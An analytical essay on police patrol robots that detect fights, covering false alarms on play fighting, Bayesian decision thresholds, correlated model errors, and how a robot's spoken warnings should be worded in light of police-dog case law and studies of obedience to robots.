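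Müller's argument also assumes that the officer who looks at the video will recognise a harmless scene and leave it alone. Müller told the Berlin hearing that Mannheim's officers don't trust the software blindly, since they wouldn't like being sent to places where nothing was happening. Knopp thought this scepticism might fade as the software improved. If an officer does send a patrol to a play fight, the harm depends on how the police treat the people they find. Everyone AlgorithmWatch's reporter spoke to at one of the Mannheim squares said that officers racially profiled the young people there. One woman said officers had made her teenage son face a wall and empty his pockets.

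False alarms could do even more harm if a robot acted on them. When a fixed camera in Hamburg mistakes a hug for strangling and an officer dismisses the alarm, the couple never find out. If a robot in the park responds to the same kind of false alarm by driving up to two children and telling them to stop, the children, their friends and their parents will see the mistake. Müller's defence would apply to the robot only if it waited for someone to look at the video before reacting.

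## From a score to a decision

When the detector on the park robot raises an alarm, the robot (or a person) still has to decide how to respond. The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and how bad each mistake would be.

### One thousand bouts

Suppose the robot passes 1,000 bouts of physical contact, 10 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other bouts. These numbers, and the figures built on them below, are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a robot in a park. The 5 per cent lies between the two false-alarm rates that Huillcen Baca and colleagues found, about 1 per cent on ordinary street clips and 11 per cent on harmless clips from just before violence.

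The detector flags 9 of the 10 attacks and about 50 of the 990 harmless bouts, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are for real attacks. This share is called the positive predictive value.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds. Ten attacks and 990 harmless bouts make the odds of an attack 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio.

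The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is not. Here it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18 / (18 + 99), or about 15 per cent. If there is no alarm, the probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this rule to software that predicts which defendants will commit violence before their trial. Such violence is also rare. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio has to be 99 for half the alarms to be true, and 891 for 90 per cent to be true. A detector that caught 90 per cent of attacks would reach 891 only if it flagged no more than about one harmless bout in 1,000. To show that it was this accurate, testers would need to run about 3,000 play fights without a false alarm.

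Half the clips in a test set such as RWF-2000 show fights, so the prior odds of a fight are 1 to 1. With the same error rates, the detector would be right in 95 per cent of its alarms.

### The playground and the street outside the bars

The base rate also differs from one patrol route to the next. If the detector's error rates stayed the same everywhere, its alarms would be worth this much:

| Place | Assumed share of contact that is an attack | Share of alarms that are true |
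|---|---|---|
| School playground | 0.3% | 5% |
| Park | 1% | 15% |
| Street outside bars at closing time | 20% | 82% |

The playground figure is the escalation rate cited in *Play fighting at the playground*, so it excludes fights that were hostile from the start. The same article reports that play fighting takes up about 5 per cent of girls' break time and 9 per cent of boys'. In a playground with 100 girls and 100 boys, about 14 children would be play fighting at any moment, so a detector would have many chances to make mistakes.

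The figure for the street is a guess. *Bad nights or bad bars*, based on 1,334 visits to large bars and clubs in Toronto, found that aggression was more frequent when people hung around after closing. *Patterns of Urban Violent Injury* also links assaults to closing time. Neither gives the share of physical contact that is an attack, because that would require counting hugs and friendly shoves too. The detector's error rates would probably also change, since the street is dark and crowded and drunk people stumble into each other.

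A score needs the same correction for the base rate. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of fights and harmless clips gives a bout a score of 0.95, and this is the right probability for that mixture. The odds of a fight are then 19 to 1, but in the park they become 19 to 99, a probability of about 16 per cent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the general formula. It assumes that only the proportions of fights and harmless bouts change, so the harmless bouts in the park would have to resemble the harmless clips in the training data. If those clips showed passengers sitting on a bus, the formula would give a precise but wrong probability.

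An estimate that draws on records of earlier incidents can be less accurate for people who are policed more heavily. Pollanen illustrates this with an invented example in which two groups are equally violent but police watch one more closely, so harmless people in that group collect more entries in their records. A tool that counts entries is right in 64 per cent of its warnings about the less-policed group but only 11 per cent of those about the closely watched group. In the same way, a robot that patrolled one housing estate every day would log more false alarms about the children there. If those logs raised the children's scores, the robot would stop their games more often.

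Officers should at least know how often the robot's alerts are right. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) suggests that the European Union's AI Act could be read as requiring makers to tell buyers that low base rates cause many false positives. Pollanen proposes printing the uncertainty on each risk report. The robot's alert could read, "About 15 in 100 alerts like this are real attacks."

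### How sure is sure enough

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability of an attack, C_FP the cost of acting when there is none, and C_FN the cost of holding back when there is one. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP and holding back costs p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

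The harm from a wrong decision need not be financial, though it is in Elkan's example. A bank refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because paying out on a fraud would cost much more than refusing a legitimate payment.

If failing to ask "Is everyone all right?" during an attack is nine times as bad as interrupting a game, the robot should ask when the probability of an attack is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If using force on two playing children is nine times as bad as withholding it during an attack, the threshold for force is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 per cent. A single alarm that puts the probability at 15 per cent is therefore enough for the robot to ask the question, but far too low for it to use force.

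Over the 1,000 bouts, if the robot asks after every alarm, it interrupts about 50 games, with a penalty of 1 each, and misses one attack, with a penalty of 9, for a total of about 59. If it never asks, the total is 90. Using force after every alarm would bring the total to about 447, compared with 10 for never using force.

C_FN should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If the attacker would ignore a question, or the robot would arrive too late, C_FN is smaller and the threshold for acting rises. Force can also injure the person it is meant to protect, which raises the threshold for using force further.

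How to weigh interrupting a game against ignoring an attack is a moral and political choice, but a programmer can make it by keeping a default. Elkan points out that standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. A programmer who leaves it there treats the two mistakes as equally bad, probably without meaning to.

Courts have a similar problem. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimise expected "justice costs", and that doing so determines how sure they must be before finding someone guilty. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many people take this to mean that jurors need to be at least 91 per cent certain, since 10 / (10 + 1) is about 0.91.

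But *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) warns that such a threshold does not itself produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. That ratio also depends on how well jurors can tell the guilty from the innocent. The same is true in the park. Missing an attack counts as nine times worse than interrupting a game, but the robot interrupts about 50 games for every attack it misses.

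When the decision is whether to use force, p has to be the probability that an attack is happening and that this particular person is the aggressor. If there is a 90 per cent chance of an attack and, given an attack, a 90 per cent chance that the robot has picked the right person, p is only 81 per cent.

### Watching for longer

More evidence can close the gap between 15 and 90 per cent. Suppose a second check is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If it also indicates an attack, the odds multiply by 18 again, rising from 18:99 to 324:99, and the probability rises to about 77 per cent. But if the robot acts only when both checks indicate an attack, it misses about two of the ten attacks instead of one.

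In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide when to stop checking, originally for quality control in factories. In his sequential test, an observer updates the odds after each new piece of evidence and keeps watching until the odds reach an upper or lower limit.

Suppose the robot keeps watching after its alarm and updates its estimate every five seconds. An interval that suggests an attack, such as one child keeping going while the other tries to get away, multiplies the odds of an attack by 3. An interval that suggests play, such as the two swapping places, divides them by 3. Four attack-like intervals in a row would raise the probability of an attack from 15 per cent to 35, 62, 83 and then 94 per cent. Three playful intervals would bring it from 15 per cent to below 1 per cent, and the robot could move on. One interval of each kind would leave it at 15 per cent.

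Wald set the limits from the error rates a user is willing to accept. If α is the share of games that the test may mistake for attacks, and β the share of attacks it may mistake for games, watching stops when the combined likelihood ratio reaches about

(1 − β) / α at the top, or β / (1 − α) at the bottom.

With α at 0.1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the upper limit is about 900, close to the 891 that Pollanen calculates for alarms that are right 90 per cent of the time. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether or not there is an attack.

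The proof assumes that the answer stays the same throughout, but a game can turn into a fight. After a minute of play, the robot would have 12 playful looks on record, and if one boy then lost his temper, it would take another minute of violence to cancel them out. CUSUM, a method E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this. It adds up the evidence for a change but keeps the total from falling below zero, so a long friendly game can't offset the evidence of a later attack.

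### Why a second look is not a second opinion

The jump from 15 to 77 per cent depends on the checks being independent, but two checks by the same camera and model are not. If the detector flagged a game because one child's face was hidden and their arms were moving fast, both will probably still be true five seconds later. Any gap in the model's training, such as a lack of play fights, also affects both checks.

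Suppose the second look flags 95 per cent of the attacks the first one caught, but also 60 per cent of the games the first one wrongly flagged. About 9 true alarms and 30 false ones remain. The probability of an attack rises only from 15 to 22 per cent, even though the robot would have logged two alarms in agreement.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that averaging a model's repeated answers removes only part of its error. When one model repeated a rough numerical estimate several times, its answers scattered independently around its own average, so averaging them removed the scatter. But the average itself could be wrong, and different models tended to be wrong on the same items in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8. Pooling 15 models did not reduce this shared error at all, whereas independent errors would have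 shrunk nearly fourfold.

Buying a second detector from another company may therefore help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

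A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

All four studies used text, so they don't show how strongly the errors of two fight detectors would be correlated. A robot maker could measure this by running both detectors on the same play fights and counting how many of the first detector's false alarms the second repeats.

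Evidence from a different source should add more. A camera on the other side of the path might show the hidden face, and a bystander who presses an alarm button has seen things the robot has not. The children's reaction to a question would also be new evidence, though it is easy to misread. A person watching the robot's video is a weaker check, because the face is hidden from them too. If that person misjudged a quarter of games and a quarter of attacks, slightly better than Boulton's playground supervisors did overall, their judgment that they were seeing an attack would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Even if their errors were independent of the detector's, their agreement would raise the probability of an attack from 15 per cent to only about 35 per cent.

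### Calibration and the option to abstain

Comparing a score with a threshold of 10 or 90 per cent makes sense only if the score is calibrated, so that among all bouts with a score of 0.7, 70 per cent are attacks. Engineers can often calibrate a detector after training by rescaling its scores. But this normally keeps the bouts in the same order, and Pollanen proves that it leaves the likelihood ratio at every cut-off unchanged. Calibration could correct an overconfident score of 0.95 to 0.15, which might stop a robot from using force, but the detector would be no better at telling attacks from games.

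A detector can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is below a set level. If its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, a detector with 90 per cent accuracy could abstain on the least confident tenth of cases and make no mistakes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why real systems fall short of this. Some cases have no clear answer, and confidence often ranks wrong answers above right ones. Ordinary calibration does little to fix the ranking because it rarely changes the order.

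Abstaining can work well on familiar material. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. It got 23.6 per cent wrong when it answered almost all of them. When Ortiz threw out every answer with a stated confidence below 0.71, 63.7 per cent of the questions still had an answer, and 9.4 per cent of those answers were wrong.

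Ortiz then cut the number of frames from as many as 18 to six. The model's average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and Ortiz concludes that it does not "know when it does not know". That conclusion is a little harsh. The error rate on all questions rose by only about four points, which did not warrant a large drop in confidence, and the same cut-off still held errors to 9.3 per cent by rejecting more answers. With six frames, the model gave a wrong answer about how a brown dog was keeping a white dog down, but its confidence was 0.70, just low enough for the cut-off to reject the answer.

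Another of Ortiz's tests raises more concern about a robot that arrives in the middle of a bout. The model's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 77 per cent when it was given only the first half of each video, and to 79 per cent with only the second half, but the probability it gave to its chosen answer stayed at about 0.87.

A model's confidence becomes a less reliable guide as scenes differ more from its training data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which calibration got worse on such data even where accuracy partly held up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and aerial images on increasingly degraded pictures. On clean pictures, abstaining on the least confident 10 per cent improved accuracy. As the pictures got worse, this gain disappeared, and for the most overconfident models, abstaining reduced accuracy. The models' confidence did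 not reveal that anything had changed, so a robot in fog or at a costume party might be wrong without its confidence falling.

Abstaining can still be useful. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which the option to abstain makes guarantees possible even when the new data can differ from the old in any way. Some of these methods can reject an entire new set of data. The robot would then need to check separately whether a park resembles the training footage at all, and switch the detector off if it doesn't.

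A robot that abstains from judging whether a fight is real or play has to take another step, such as moving to a better angle or passing the video to a person. If it simply moves on, the result for a child under attack is the same as if it had judged the fight to be play.

### What waiting costs

In the sequential test, the robot took 20 seconds to go from 15 per cent to more than 90, and if the bout was an attack, someone was being hit throughout.

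The threshold can account for the harm done during a delay. Suppose an attack would last a minute and do its 9 units of harm evenly, so that a 20-second delay allows 3 units. If p is the probability of an attack, waiting causes 3p units of harm on average. Asking at once causes 1 − p on average, because it interrupts a game, which counts as 1 unit, whenever there is no attack. Even if 20 more seconds of video would show for certain whether it was an attack, waiting is worthwhile only when 3p is less than 1 − p, which means when p is below 25 per cent.

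When an alarm means a 15 per cent chance of an attack, the robot could therefore be right to wait for more video before asking, but only if that video would clear more than about half of the games without clearing any attacks by mistake. Another look by the same camera and model would not be enough, because it clears only 40 per cent of the games in the example above. Outside the bars, where an alarm means an 82 per cent chance of an attack, the robot should ask immediately.

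The harm in a real attack isn't spread evenly over time. In the underpass video, a single punch knocked a man unconscious, and a robot that watched for 20 seconds before acting would have been too late to prevent it. In other attacks, the worst harm comes at the end, when the victim can no longer defend himself.

The case for waiting is much stronger for using force, because a mistake does much more harm. But the robot can ask its question at 15 per cent and keep filming while it waits for an answer, rather than spend those 20 seconds in silence.

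## The announcement and the request to stop

When an alarm means only a 15 per cent chance of an attack, the robot should first ask a question, such as "Is everyone all right?" A request to stop makes sense if the children don't answer or if the evidence of an attack gets stronger. In both cases, the robot has to get the attention of two children who are focused on each other and may never have met a police robot.

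Police have rules on the warnings that armed officers and dog handlers give, but no known standard covers a robot that interrupts a fight. The following sequence is a synthesis of those rules and of research on how people react to robots:

1. Become visible at a distance. The robot turns on its lights, approaches slowly from where both children can see it, and stops a few metres away. A machine that appears suddenly could frighten them into running.
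2. Say that it is a police robot, and whether a person is watching. The children can then tell it from a toy or a delivery robot, and know whether anyone can hear their answer.
3. Say what it has seen. "One of you is holding the other down" accuses nobody of a crime, and the children can correct it if it's wrong.
4. Ask for one simple action. Someone in the middle of a fight is unlikely to follow a list of instructions, and the robot can check a single action more easily.
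5. Wait. People need time to hear the request, understand it and untangle themselves.
6. Repeat the request with a light, a gesture or another language. Saying the same words again won't help someone who is deaf or doesn't speak the language.

The full announcement might be, "Police robot. An officer is watching. One of you is holding the other down. Let go." At an ordinary speaking pace, its 16 words take about six seconds. In that time, the attack in the earlier example, which does 9 units of harm in a minute, would do about 1 unit, the same harm as interrupting a game.

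That delay is too long if one child has an arm around the other's neck, because pressure on both sides of the neck can make a person pass out in about ten seconds. In that case, the robot should say "Let go!" first and introduce itself afterwards.

"An officer is watching" also has to be true. It would have been false in Huntington Park, where officers could not see the robot's video.

### The legal duty to warn

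The nearest international rule is Principle 10 of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which are not a treaty. It applies only when an officer may use a firearm, such as against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Officers must identify themselves, give a clear warning that they intend to shoot, and leave people enough time to react. They may skip the warning if it would put them at undue risk, create a risk of death or serious harm to others, or be "clearly inappropriate or pointless".

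An officer who speaks through a robot from a control room is in no danger, so the exception for officers' safety would rarely apply. The exception for other people's safety still could, for example if an attacker is holding a knife to a child's throat and a sudden voice from a loudspeaker might put the child in more danger.

American law has had a similar rule for deadly force since *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis officer looking for a burglar found Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, crouching by a fence. The officer called out "police, halt", but Garner began to climb the fence, and the officer shot him in the back of the head. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if the suspect threatens an officer with a weapon or there is probable cause to believe he has committed a crime involving serious physical harm. Even then, they must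 give some warning "where feasible".

In two words, the officer said who he was and what he wanted, but he didn't mention shooting. The ruling depended on how dangerous Garner was, so it offers little guidance on what a good warning should contain.

Rulings on police dogs are more useful for the robot in the park, because a dog also acts at a distance from its handler and may find the wrong person. The leading case is *Kuha v. City of Minnetonka* (2004), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Jeffrey Kuha ran from a traffic stop over undimmed headlights. About half an hour later, a dog trained to bite and hold found him in tall grass and bit through an artery near his groin. The officers had given no warning. The court held that a jury could find it unreasonable to use such a dog without a warning and a chance to surrender peacefully, although there may be "exceptional cases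 where a warning is not feasible".

The judges wanted a warning because it makes surrender more likely, which also protects the officers, and because it lets innocent people leave. Police dogs do bite innocent people. In the Fourth Circuit case *Melgar v. Greene* (2010), an officer was using a police dog to find a lost and drunk 13-year-old boy when the dog accidentally bit the boy. The boy's father sued, but the court granted the officer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they have broken clearly established law.

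Later cases have narrowed the reasons that excuse officers from giving a warning. In the Eighth Circuit's *Cameron v. City of Des Moines* (2026), officers had a warrant to arrest Tyrone Cameron for murder and believed he was armed. (A jury later acquitted him of the murder.) He jumped off a roof and tried to run, and a handler released a dog without warning him. The court agreed that Cameron might have been dangerous, but said the officers had not explained why a warning would have made him more dangerous. An officer had shouted "Hey, Tyrone!", which got his attention but gave him no chance to surrender.

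The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a similar view of two Colorado deputies who sent a dog into a house with a broken window, where a man turned out to be asleep. The deputies had thought there might be a hostage. According to Courthouse News' *Colorado deputies who sicced police dog on sleeping man not protected* (2025), the court said it was already clear that police may not use force without warning on a non-violent, non-resisting suspect "who is given no chance to comply".

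These rulings mostly decide whether a lawsuit can go ahead. At that stage, judges assume the injured person's version of any disputed facts is true, so a jury might still find for the police.

### Did they hear it?

A loud warning isn't enough if it doesn't reach the person it's meant for. In the Eighth Circuit's *TonyaMarie Adams v. Nathan Trimble* (2023), police in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were searching at night for men who had fled from a crashed car. Two officers announced over their car loudspeakers that a dog would find and bite anyone who didn't surrender. A third officer, Nathan Trimble, was searching nearby with his own dog and gave no warning. His dog bit a boy who was lying under a metal trailer.

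The boy testified that he had heard nothing. A teenager on a garage roof 40 to 50 feet from the boy said he had heard the warnings. The court let the lawsuit continue, because a jury could believe the boy. One judge dissented, arguing that the right question was whether Trimble could reasonably have expected the boy to hear his colleagues' warnings.

None of these cases involved a robot, and a robot that only speaks isn't using force. But an officer who reaches the park after the robot has spoken might rely on its announcement, as Trimble relied on his colleagues' loudspeakers. If one of the children says he heard nothing, a log showing that the robot played its message won't prove that he heard it. The robot could at least record the sound where it stands, and the officer could repeat the warning in person.

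Under a 1992 model policy from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which the Eighth Circuit quoted in *Kuha*, handlers should give a warning that everyone can hear if possible, repeat it and allow a reasonable time for surrender before they release a dog. In another case that the court cited, officers in Los Angeles gave three warnings in English and Spanish before they sent a dog into a theatre. Police in Washington, DC, have to ask whether anyone inside a building is a child, is deaf, speaks a foreign language or has a disability before they release a dog, according to the Police Executive Research Forum, an American research organisation.

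In a park there's usually nobody to ask, so the robot should assume from the start that its words may not work. A flashing light can't replace the sound, because someone whose face is in the grass won't see it.

A warning doesn't by itself make force lawful. In the Fourth Circuit's *Harrold v. Hagen* (2026), body-camera video showed officers in Virginia shouting at least six warnings about a dog while they searched a car dealership. They found Richard Harrold, an unarmed man with one lower leg missing. According to his complaint, he was curled up on the floor when the handler set the dog on him. The lower court dismissed the case largely because of the warnings. The appeals court reinstated it, over one judge's dissent, because a person who poses no threat and resists only passively has a right not to have a dog set on him for no good reason. Similarly, a robot's log of six unanswered requests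 would not by itself show that force was justified.

### What the robot can threaten

Many police warnings include a threat. Rules on firearms for the British security forces, printed in Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament, prescribe the words "Army/Police: stop or I fire" or something similar. In a few words, the soldier or officer tells people who is speaking, what to do and what will happen otherwise. Under Stanford Law School's *Canines Policy* (2025), a model policy for police forces, handlers should likewise explain that the dog may bite before they send it to seize someone.

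An unarmed robot has nothing comparable to announce, and bluffing would be a bad idea. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has proposed banning police from using robots to threaten people physically. The proposal would also ban robots from blocking a person's way, except to keep people away from a hazard or during a search and rescue. Under those rules, the robot in the park could still say, "I am calling an officer." Those words are mild enough for two children who are only playing, and an attacker may take them seriously if officers in that town usually turn up.

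### "Freeze", "stop" or "step apart"

Police shout "freeze" to protect the officer, because a person who stops moving can't reach for a weapon. A weapon is less of a threat to the robot, and in a wrestling match the word could leave the victim worse off. If one child is choking the other and both obey, the choke hold stays in place. A pinned child stays pinned, and a friend pulling the attacker away has to stop.

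Standing still makes more sense near a police dog than in a fight, where the danger may come from a hold in which nobody is moving. Under the Washington guidance, officers guarding the edge of a search area should not run if they meet a dog team, because running may attract the dog.

"Freeze" is also an idiom that not everyone knows. On 17 October 1992, Yoshihiro Hattori, a 16-year-old Japanese exchange student, was looking for a Halloween party in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and went to the wrong house. The homeowner, Rodney Peairs, came to the door with a revolver and shouted "Freeze!" Hattori kept coming towards him, saying he was there for the party, and Peairs shot him dead. A jury acquitted Peairs of manslaughter in 1993, and Hattori's parents later won damages in a civil court.

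Nobody can know what Hattori was thinking. The usual explanation is that he didn't understand the word "freeze", but he may also have taken the gun for part of a Halloween costume. Children in the park could make similar mistakes. A child who speaks little English may not know what "freeze" means, and one who knows the word may think of the party game in which everyone stands still when the music stops. Peairs also treated Hattori's step forward as a threat, although Hattori was probably just trying to explain himself.

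"Stop" is a better word. It's short, most people learning English learn it early, and it appears on road signs in many countries. But it's unclear what to stop. An attacker might stop punching but keep his grip, while the victim hears the same order and stops trying to get free.

"Step apart" tells people what to do next. Obeying it breaks the contact, and the robot doesn't need to know who started the fight, which the models tested on A³Bench were very bad at working out. The robot can also check the result easily, because even a detector that only draws boxes around people can measure the gap between them. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, accepts that engineers might build a robot that recognises a gesture such as raised hands. He considers it much harder to build one that applies the law on the use of force, so it helps if the robot asks for something it can see.

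The phrase also doesn't suit two children on the ground, because they can't step anywhere and the one underneath can't move until the other lets go. "Let go" would be clearer there. Only the person with the grip can carry out that order, so the robot can say it without choosing between them.

Sometimes people shouldn't let go. A girl may be holding her little brother to keep him from running into the road, or a victim may have caught his attacker's wrist to block the next punch. "Step apart" could also make someone with a neck injury get up when he should lie still. This is another reason to ask "Is everyone all right?" first when there is no obvious danger, and to have a person listen to the answer.

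"Let go" seems best when one person is holding another, and "step apart" when both are on their feet. "Stop" can come before either to get attention. "Freeze" is the worst choice for ending a struggle. These judgments are based on what the words mean, since nobody seems to have tested them on people who are grappling.

### Do people do what a robot tells them?

A robot that only stands there may have little effect. ZME Science (2016) describes an experiment in which people took as much food when a robot was guarding it as when the robot was absent. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University who commented on the result, thought that people didn't expect the robot to object or report them. If he is right, people will notice a police robot when it comes into view, but it will have little other effect until it speaks.

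Researchers in Sydney tested a robot that did speak, on passers-by who hadn't signed up for an experiment. On two Sunday afternoons, they parked a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, in front of one of a building's main exits, leaving room to walk round it. The robot told everyone who approached that the exit was closed and asked them to use another one 30 metres away.

In one version of the test, the robot held a sign and repeated its request in a low voice, and 29 of 37 people obeyed (78 per cent). In the other version it had no sign, but if someone kept coming, it raised its body and spread its arms, and 29 of 48 people obeyed (60 per cent). People rated the second version as more aggressive, by 2.35 to 1.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they did see its movements as threatening.

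The researchers suspect that people obeyed because they trusted the robot, not because it frightened them. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. With groups this small, a gap of this size could easily be chance, and the less aggressive robot also had a sign confirming what it said. The results do suggest that looming over people doesn't reliably make them obey. Looming might also frighten children and put them within reach of the robot's arms, so there's little reason to try it in the park.

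The request was also easy, since people only had to walk 30 metres to another door, yet between a fifth and two-fifths refused. Stopping would be much harder for someone angry enough to hit a child.

People sometimes obey robots even when they don't want to. In a laboratory study by Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015), *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, about half the participants said they wanted to stop a tedious task but continued because a robot told them to. The researchers found no effect from the robot's body or from whether people thought it was acting on its own. How much authority people thought the robot had seemed to matter more.

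That authority may belong to the humans behind the robot. *Authoritative Robots* points out that robots in such experiments have usually been introduced as legitimate experimenters or linked to a human authority figure. A patrol robot that meets two strangers in a park has no one to introduce it, so it has to identify itself through its markings and its first sentence.

Thompson's *How To Peacefully Coexist With Robots* describes a museum robot used by Illah Nourbakhsh, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, that would say, "Excuse me. We are having a tour with these lovely people." Visitors quickly moved aside, and Nourbakhsh thought they did this out of respect for the people on the tour, not for the robot. Saying "An officer is watching" may likewise do more to make people comply than a deeper voice or a larger robot. It hasn't been tested on people who are fighting, though,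 and Geiskkovitch and colleagues' result gives some reason for doubt, since their participants obeyed about equally whether or not they thought the robot was autonomous.

Thompson also reports that Knightscope's K5 protects itself with a loud screech, and that children who had been blocking its way ran off when they heard it. The screech might well end a play fight, but it might also scatter the attacker, the victim and every witness before anyone knew who needed help.

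No field study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often people comply when a police robot or drone tells them to stop fighting. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) looks at whether the public accepts and trusts a security robot more when it can offer rewards, but people may accept a robot without obeying it. The closest thing to evidence on compliance is SUPCON's own claim that its traffic robots reduced offences.

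### A robot that interrupted children's quarrels

One experiment is much closer to the scene in the park. In *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018) had 32 pairs of children aged three to six play for 50 minutes with Keepon, a soft yellow robot less than 30 centimetres tall. The researchers provoked disputes by supplying only one of certain toys, such as a single controller for a remote-control car.

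The design was clever, though it lacked half the conditions of a real playground. Keepon ran the session in both groups and told the children when to change activities, but it stepped in when they quarrelled in only one group. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from what the robot said about the conflict, not from the novelty of having a robot in the room.

When a dispute began, Keepon said, "Stop. I see a conflict happening." It then asked the children how everyone could get what they wanted, and offered suggestions if they had no ideas. Travers (2018) reports in *How a Social Robot Helped Kids Fight Less* that children in this group were about four times as likely to settle their disputes constructively, for example by taking turns or trading. Shen and colleagues concluded that a key part of the robot's job was to point out that a conflict had started.

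This is the best evidence for telling people what the robot has seen. Keepon didn't say who was to blame, and it didn't need to identify them. "One of you is holding the other down" could work similarly by making the two wrestlers notice how their game looks from outside. If one of them is no longer having fun, it also gives him an opening to say so.

But the children had a lot of help. The researchers had told them beforehand what a conflict was, and that they would hear a whistle and the robot would then assist them. An experimenter stayed in the room throughout. Most importantly, a person in another room controlled Keepon, so the robot never had to detect a quarrel itself. The disputes were about toys, and a child who wants a toy car's controller has much less reason to ignore a robot than one who is losing a fight. Travers adds that most of the families were fairly well off, and the researchers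 thought other children might need a different approach.

Schools could at least copy the preparation. A robot that visits a class, shows the children its lights and lets them practise "let go" and "step apart" would be familiar to them when it later crosses the playground. A patrol robot in a public park can't do this for every visitor, but a sign at the gate could explain what it does and who is watching.

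### When a warning makes force more likely

The clearest examples of a machine that gives a warning before it can use force are military sentry guns built by South Korean companies. They detect people at long range and play spoken messages to them. DoDAAM's Super aEgis II plays a recorded order to turn back, with a threat to shoot. Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1, designed for the border with North Korea, can prompt an approaching person for a password.

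There seem to be no public figures on how many people have obeyed either gun, and even good figures would have little bearing on the park. Anyone who walks towards a sentry gun in a closed military zone shouldn't be there, and can always comply safely by turning back. The children have every right to be on the grass, and the robot hasn't determined whether they are doing anything wrong.

Police dogs offer better evidence of what happens when an animal gives the warning. A dog trained to "bite and hold" bites the person it finds and holds on until the handler calls it off. A dog trained to "bark and hold" (also called "find and bark") stops in front of the person and barks, and is supposed to bite only if the person tries to get away. The second method sounds much gentler. Stanford's model policy requires it for searches, and the US Justice Department required the police in Prince George's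 County, Maryland, to use it.

Bark-and-hold training may not make apprehensions gentler. The Police Executive Research Forum cites a 2006 study by Charlie Mesloh, who found that bark-and-hold dogs bit in a higher proportion of apprehensions than bite-and-hold dogs. Mesloh suggested that handlers released the barking dogs more freely because they assumed the dogs would decide correctly whether to bite. The Forum also objects that bark and hold leaves the decision to use force to the dog, when the handler should make it.

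Mesloh's result is uncertain. *A One Health Approach to Public Safety*, a review of police dogs in the United States, reports that published bite ratios range from 14 to 44 per cent and that there is very little data. Police forces define bites differently, so the Forum advises against comparing their ratios. Handlers who use barking dogs may also face different suspects. The Forum calls for more research on the method. A force that controls when its handlers release a dog could well see the opposite result, with fewer bites after a barking stage.

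Still, Mesloh's explanation would apply to robots too. Operators who have to send an officer to every alarm will consider a doubtful one carefully. If they can first send a robot to ask people politely to stop, they may no longer look closely at the video because they assume the robot will resolve the situation. The robot would then interrupt more games, and more of its unanswered requests would be reported to officers as refusals to stop.

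Police could find out whether this is happening by logging each time the robot approaches people, what it says, whether they comply, and whether they turn out to be fighting or playing. If police logged only the fights it stopped, they would miss the times it interrupted a game. The Forum wants similar records for police dogs, covering every deployment and every surrender because of a dog, as well as every bite.

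## What the response to a warning shows

If one of the two children keeps moving after the robot in the park says, "Let go," he isn't necessarily the aggressor, since an innocent child might also fail to stop. Police may well treat his failure to stop as important, though. Harmon (2023), in *Law and Orders*, points out that American officers usually can't use force until they have given an order, and that their departments offer almost no guidance on how or when to give one. If officers treated the robot's request like one of their own orders, they could be closer to using force on a child who ignored it.

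But the child who is still moving after the warning may be the one underneath, trying to get out. His attacker can keep hold of him without moving. Movement would identify the aggressor only if attackers kept moving more often than victims did, and in a struggle on the ground, victims could easily be the ones who keep moving more often.

### Innocent reasons for carrying on

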